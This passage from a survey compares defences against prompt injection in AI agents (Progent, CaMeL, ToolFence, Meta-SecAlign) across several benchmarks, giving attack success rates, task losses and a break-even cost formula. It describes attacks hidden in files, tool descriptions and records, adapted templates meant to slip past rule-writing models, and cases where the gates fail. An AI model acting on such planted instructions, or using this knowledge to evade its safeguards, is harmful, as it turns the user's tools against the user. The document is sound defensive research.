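| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent blocked about five in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In banking, it prevented most attacks without losing any tasks, but in the workspace setting it halved the agent's useful work, even though no attack had succeeded there without it. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, to write and update the rules.

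The adapted attack is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. It used a single hand-written template, meant to make the harmful step look acceptable to the model that updates the rules. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, which would explain why this attack did worse than the standard one. They did not test algorithmically optimised attacks or attacks that use only permitted calls. They work for LaunchSafe, which bases its agent-security tools on this kind of enforcement. They state most of these limits in the paper and call the result one small data point.

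### Gates that did not help

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) reached a much less favourable result in *INFUSE*. They built 40 software tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying a system, and 56 attacks hidden in files, terminal output and other places the agent would look. The agent worked in an isolated container and acted only through typed shell commands.

The study adapted two system-level defences to this setting and tested each on 200 combinations of task and attack per model. A language model judged whether the attack had compromised the agent and whether the agent had finished its task.

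| Model | Attack success: none | CaMeL-style gate | Progent | Tasks completed: none | CaMeL-style gate | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
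| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Neither gate clearly reduced attack success on any model. The only change too large to explain by chance was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. A cost limit had cut that model's runs short in the main benchmark, so its attack success rate without a gate may be too low to serve as a baseline.

Meta-SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, did better. Attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against its 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 25.8% for the Llama model it was built on. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 7.8% and 29.6%.

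The shell is one of several possible causes of the contrast with AgentDojo. A payment tool has a recipient field that a rule can check, but one line of shell commands can edit a file, install a package and contact a server. Nguyen and colleagues had to break each command into parts and compare them with a list of permitted operations. Even a perfect list would not prevent all damage, because an agent allowed to edit a program to repair it could also make harmful edits.

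The choice of agent software affects whether attacks in this benchmark succeed. Only 22.4% of 456 successful attacks worked again when replayed in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with more structured tools. Some of that drop would have appeared in any repeat, because every replayed attack had been chosen for having succeeded once. The replays also ran without the gates, so the result doesn't show that the gates would work better with structured tools.

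Simplification probably matters more for CaMeL, because Nguyen and colleagues left out its interpreter and quarantined model and kept only a check on commands, with rules drawn from the user's request. The planning model therefore still read the planted text and could act on it with any command the rules allowed. They tested a command filter, so their results are weak evidence about CaMeL itself.

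The scoring may also have understated the benefit. The judge had to count an agent as compromised if it showed any sign of following planted instructions, even partially. A gate can stop a harmful command without changing the model's decision to issue it, so a blocked attempt could still count as a success for the attacker. Across the whole benchmark, separate checks found no concrete trace of the attack in about 39% of the runs that the judge called compromised. Meta-SecAlign's training changes what the model tries to do, so this measure captures its full effect.

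Badly drawn rules would also explain why Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with reported figures. Its rules were blocking a lot of legitimate work, and the judge's verdicts did not show that they were also stopping harmful commands. The published comparison can't separate these causes, although the scoring and the missing parts of CaMeL seem enough to explain most of the null result. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations for the shell.

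Meta-SecAlign's advantage also calls for caution because INFUSE used attacks fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks Nasr and colleagues adapted to Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time.

### ToolFence and the price of CaMeL

Li and colleagues compared their own defence, ToolFence, with the full CaMeL design and ten other defences. They used AgentDojo, ASB and two benchmarks that test other routes of attack: MCPTox, which plants instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads during a long task. These are their results with Alibaba's Qwen3-max.

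| Benchmark | Attack success: none | CaMeL | ToolFence | Tasks completed without an attack: none | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

Both systems stopped every attack on AgentDojo but let through roughly a third of those on AgentLAB, so a perfect result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of results on another.

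ToolFence was also much faster than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo cases, a run averaged 6.3 seconds without protection, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL. CaMeL has a model write a program and often rewrite it, while most of ToolFence's checks are ordinary code that needs no model call.

CaMeL's effect on task completion varies a lot between studies. In its developers' tests with OpenAI's o3, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Completion fell by 23 percentage points with Qwen3-max, and by more than 33 in the AgentSys tests with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL seems to reduce completion more with weaker models, though it provides the same guarantee.

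Li and colleagues also tested which parts of a permission stop unauthorised tool calls, using 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones. A permission that named only the tool allowed 89% of the unauthorised calls. Adding the source of each argument, the stage of the task and a limit on uses reduced this to below 2% without blocking any legitimate calls. Most of the improvement came from the stage condition and the limit on uses, but the researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls specifically to test these, so the proportions are weak evidence about real attacks.

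Five unauthorised calls still got through, all from one task in which the user's request described the attacker's account as belonging to a new landlord. ToolFence correctly traced the account number to the user, but did not detect that this trusted user was passing on untrusted text.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo may also make defences that depend on a plan look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026; a different team from ToolFence's) argue in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20, because they also count tasks whose steps depend on a file's contents. By either count, most of the tasks suit an agent that decides everything at the start.

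AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. For example, a bank transfer above $500 stops until the agent fetches a one-time code from the user's inbox. The agent has to follow the instruction to fetch the code even though it comes from outside, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer 33 tools, compared with AgentDojo's 20.

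| Model | Tasks completed: none | Progent | CaMeL | Attack success: none | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Its perfect security score means little here, because an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted text. Progent can adjust its rules, but Li and colleagues found that with so many tools it often assigned the wrong permissions. These errors built up over a long task until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

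A company should expect smaller losses than these, for two reasons. All 60 tasks in the test need replanning, while only some office work does. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask were scoring badly. CaMeL and similar systems are designed to ask for approval when a task needs replanning, so this instruction removed their main way of handling such tasks.

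Without any defence, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than 1% of the time, which left Progent almost nothing to prevent. Li and colleagues think the newest models were probably trained on such well-known templates. Attacks written for AgentDyn's own scenarios succeeded somewhat more often, 3.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. The researchers still consider these attacks weak, so a determined attacker may succeed more often.

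### When the protection pays for itself

An attack success rate isn't an amount of damage. To compare the benefit with the cost, suppose that an agent meets planted text in a share *q* of its tasks. Protection lowers attack success from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and the share of completed tasks from *u*₀ to *u*₁. If a successful attack costs *L* on average and a completed task is worth *V*, protection is worth having when

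*q*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > (*u*₀ − *u*₁)*V*.

Nobody has a reliable value for *q*. If planted text turns up in one task in a thousand, the results above give these break-even points:

| Defence and test | Fall in attack success | Fall in completed tasks | A successful attack must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2 points | 2.0 points | 94 completed tasks |
| CaMeL, Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2 points | 23.2 points | 1,100 completed tasks |
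| Progent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, AgentDyn | 0.7 points | 55.0 points | 81,000 completed tasks |

A stolen customer database could easily cost more than a thousand routine tasks are worth, so even losing as many tasks as CaMeL does may be acceptable for an agent with access to one. Losing most of an agent's work is much harder to justify when attacks are rare and the model already resists them. The calculation leaves out model calls and waiting time, and it overstates the loss if an employee can finish a blocked task by hand. It also understates the benefit if real attackers are better than the benchmark's.

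### From simulated offices to real ones

None of these studies measured an agent in use at a company. They ran in simulated applications or containers, where the researchers controlled the data and knew where every attack was. AgentDojo has no twenty-year-old customer records, staff notes that quote outsiders, or automations that pay a refund when a field changes. It also doesn't supply labels, so testing on it can't show how often a company would assign the wrong ones.

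Simulations can also make attackers too strong. In AgentDojo, planted text can appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, which an outsider normally couldn't edit. AgentDyn allows planted text only in places such as an advertising banner.

A company can get better figures for its own agent by running the policy checks for a few weeks without enforcing them. The log would show which calls the checks would have blocked or sent for approval, and employees could identify the legitimate ones to measure how much real work enforcement would disrupt. To measure the benefit, the company could plant harmless test instructions in its own mailboxes and tickets and see which ones lead to a tool call that the checks would have let through.
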